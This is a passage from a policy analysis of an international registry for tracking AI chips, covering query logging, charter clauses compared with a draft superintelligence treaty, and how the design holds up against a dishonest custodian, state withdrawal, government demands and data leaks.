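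| Failed check | The Kenyan custodian learns that all 2,048 chips are unconfirmed. BIS learns this about the 20 it checks |
| Notice and answer | The consortium learns which check failed and why that matters. The custodian learns about the cable |
| Review | The reviewer sees both sides' evidence, including BIS's secret tip. The public gets a summary without names |
| Correction | The reviewer learns which authorities had received "unknown", and they learn the new answer |

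Nobody learns what the universities compute.

### A log of every question

The registry hides each question from the custodian, so only a log can expose an official who abuses the registry. Certificate transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, is a working example. Websites prove their identity with certificates, and any one of many certification authorities can issue a false certificate by mistake. Many browsers therefore reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that at least two public logs contain it. The logs let a site's owner find false certificates, but they don't stop authorities from issuing them.

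The owner still has to check the log. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that a certification authority called Fina issued 12 certificates without permission for one of Cloudflare's internet addresses between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said they were internal tests. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, when outsiders reported them, and it mishandled the first two reports. Cloudflare runs such logs itself and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates, but its own alerts missed this kind of certificate. It had also left alerts off for some domains because it was getting too many.

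Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* describes a similar problem with alerts for more than 650,000 customer domains, which also flagged routine certificates that Cloudflare issued for those customers. A chip registry should probably send owners a short monthly statement instead of an alert for every question. It could also copy the browsers' rule by having a custodian's computer answer only questions that come with proof that two logs have recorded them.

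Logs have also helped people uncover misuse by officials. Flock Safety runs a network of number-plate cameras that American police forces can search, and officers enter a reason for each search. The digital-rights group EFF obtained records of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies. Hundreds of these searches concerned political protests. One official searched 83,345 cameras with the note "had an abortion, search for female". After EFF published its findings, Illinois began an audit and several cities dropped the system. EFF campaigns against these cameras, but its evidence comes from entries the agencies wrote themselves.

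The logs also show how a system's purpose can drift. Police in Buford used the cameras to check whether pupils lived in the school district, and these checks made up three-quarters of all searches over three months of 2026, according to EFF.

A chip registry might not get the same scrutiny. Some officers gave vague reasons for their searches, and a registry's users could too. EFF also got the data through public records requests, which would not normally work against an international body. The charter would therefore have to require a case number for each question and regular publication of the totals.

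Two works on logging suggest how to build it. *VAMS* (2018) proposes that officials sign each request, so that the log can later prove who made it, and that the system tolerate some dishonest log servers. *SoK* (2023) describes logs whose raw contents only chosen auditors can decrypt.

Owners should learn how often authorities ask about their chips, but a smuggler could use that number as a warning. Routine random checks would help hide an investigation. If these checks covered 1% of the consortium's chips each month, it would expect about 20 questions, and two or three more would not stand out. The reviewer could disclose the reasons once a case closed.

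### What the charter would have to say

The most complete draft charter for tracking AI chips is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its aim is more drastic than a registry's, which explains many of the differences in the table.

| Clause | Combined design | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To confirm where chips are and find diverted ones | To prevent superintelligence. The United States and China receive all data unfiltered |
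| Admission | Any public authority that passes a security audit | Any state may join, but the council starts with only the United States and China |
| Exit | 12 months' notice, during which other members answer questions about the chips on record | 12 months' notice, during which the state gives up or disables its larger clusters |
| Votes | A majority in each of three groups. Members can't vote on complaints against themselves | Council members decide by consensus, and each has a veto |
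| Query log | A signed, sealed entry for every question, with totals published quarterly | Logs of access to training data, but none for the chip register |
| Deletion | Timings after 30 days, and entries five years after the chip is scrapped | No date |
| Funding | $1 per chip per year | Contributions from council members |
| Appeals | Open to every registrant in any country | Open only to states, which have five days to explain themselves |
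| Access-seeking actors | Five of 15 seats, with paid staff | No reserved seats, though the council may invite other states to its discussions |

The voting rules would be the hardest part to negotiate. In the combined design, countries that make chips, countries that own many and countries that need access would each have five seats, and a decision would need three votes in each group. Kenya and two other countries that need access could then block a new fee or form. The draft treaty gives the United States and China vetoes because no agreement would work without both countries, and they would probably demand vetoes over a chip registry too. They could perhaps be allowed to veto new purposes, as long as they couldn't veto the reviewer's rulings.

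Software could also enforce the charter's purpose clause. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed AI chips that would accept new rules only if enough authorised parties had signed them. Owners could always return to a minimal set of rules. Similarly, custodians' computers could reject any new type of question unless ten of the 15 members had signed it. If members later regretted adding a question, each custodian could go back to answering only the original one.

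Admitting authorities instead of states would make it easier to include Taiwan, which many governments do not recognise as a state. The draft treaty notes that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States.

ICT4Peace (2026), a foundation that works on technology and peace, calls for "a funded seat at the table" for developing countries in global AI governance. If each of the five seats cost $300,000 a year for staff and travel, together they would use 7.5% of the $20 million in fees. The Kenyan consortium would pay $2,048 a year.

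The system's commitments are permanent, but a custodian can still delete an entry by destroying it and its salt. The old hash is then useless to anyone who finds it.

### If a custodian lies

Suppose the Kenyan custodian helps the consortium sell 300 chips and keeps answering "yes". Cryptography would make this harder. The custodian can't change its past commitments, and it can't forge signed replies from the chips without their secret keys. Servers run by other members could also time the replies. The gun registry's security proof assumes everyone follows the procedure, so each answer would also need a proof that it matches the published commitment.

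None of this would reveal a sale to a buyer in Uganda, because the chips would still be within 3,000 km. Someone other than the custodian has to visit the hall to discover that the chips are missing, and only the charter can give foreign inspectors that right. Chips that never appeared on any maker's list would still go undetected, and these could include most of Huawei's output if China stayed out.

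### If a state withdraws

Kenya's government might leave the registry after a dispute. As in the gun registry design, backups in other countries could combine their shares of the Kenyan key and keep answering questions during the 12-month notice period. But the records would immediately start to go out of date, because Kenya could stop updating them and refuse inspections.

The notice period is a legal promise that would be hard to enforce. The other members' main leverage would be the future supply of chips. The draft treaty presumes that chip sales to non-members will be refused, and a similar rule would worry Kenya much more than China. The treaty also requires a departing state to give up or disable its larger clusters. The combined design omits this requirement because the consortium would lose $70 million of hardware over a decision it did not make.

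If the United States withdrew, the registry would lose the serial numbers of most new chips. No clause could make up for that.

### If a government demands everything

A foreign government that seized a copy of the shared layer would get encrypted entries, hashes and sealed questions. It could learn something from the timing of changes, but not who owned the chips. It would need three of the five keyholders to decrypt the directory, so the charter should not let any country host more than two.

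A government could instead try to collect the data through ordinary questions. If the keyholders allowed each authority 10,000 questions a day, asking about 20 million chips would take five and a half years. Many of the chips would be scrap by then, and the answers would not include the owners' names.

Cryptography gives the consortium almost no protection from its own government. The Kenyan custodian has the key to the Kenyan records, and the police could order it to hand over those records. Only Kenyan law could stop the police, for example by requiring a judge to approve each request. A charter could oblige Kenya to pass such a law, but a determined government could repeal it.

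Publishing the number of demands would at least let outsiders watch for abuse. The FBI can use national security letters to demand customer records without a judge's approval, and both the government and some companies publish counts of these letters. *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (2024) found the counts broadly consistent, but also found errors in the official data, which the government corrected after the researchers reported them. Custodians and police forces could publish separate counts in the same way. The counts would show if demands rose sharply, but not whether any demand was justified.

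### If the records leak

If hackers broke into the Kenyan custodian's computers and found its key, they could read the owner and site of every chip in Kenya. They would get no other country's entries, and no timings older than 30 days. The salts would protect only the entries that the hackers had not read.

Encryption can't stop an employee with permission to read the records from photographing a screen. The charter could require the custodian to tell owners about a leak within a few days and to pay for the damage, which the OPCW does not do. Setting aside ten cents of each $1 fee would raise $2 million a year for these payments. That would cover many small claims, but not a cloud company's loss of its largest customer.

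The consortium would probably lose little, since newspapers would already have reported a public purchase of this size, but a company that had kept its capacity secret could not undo the disclosure.
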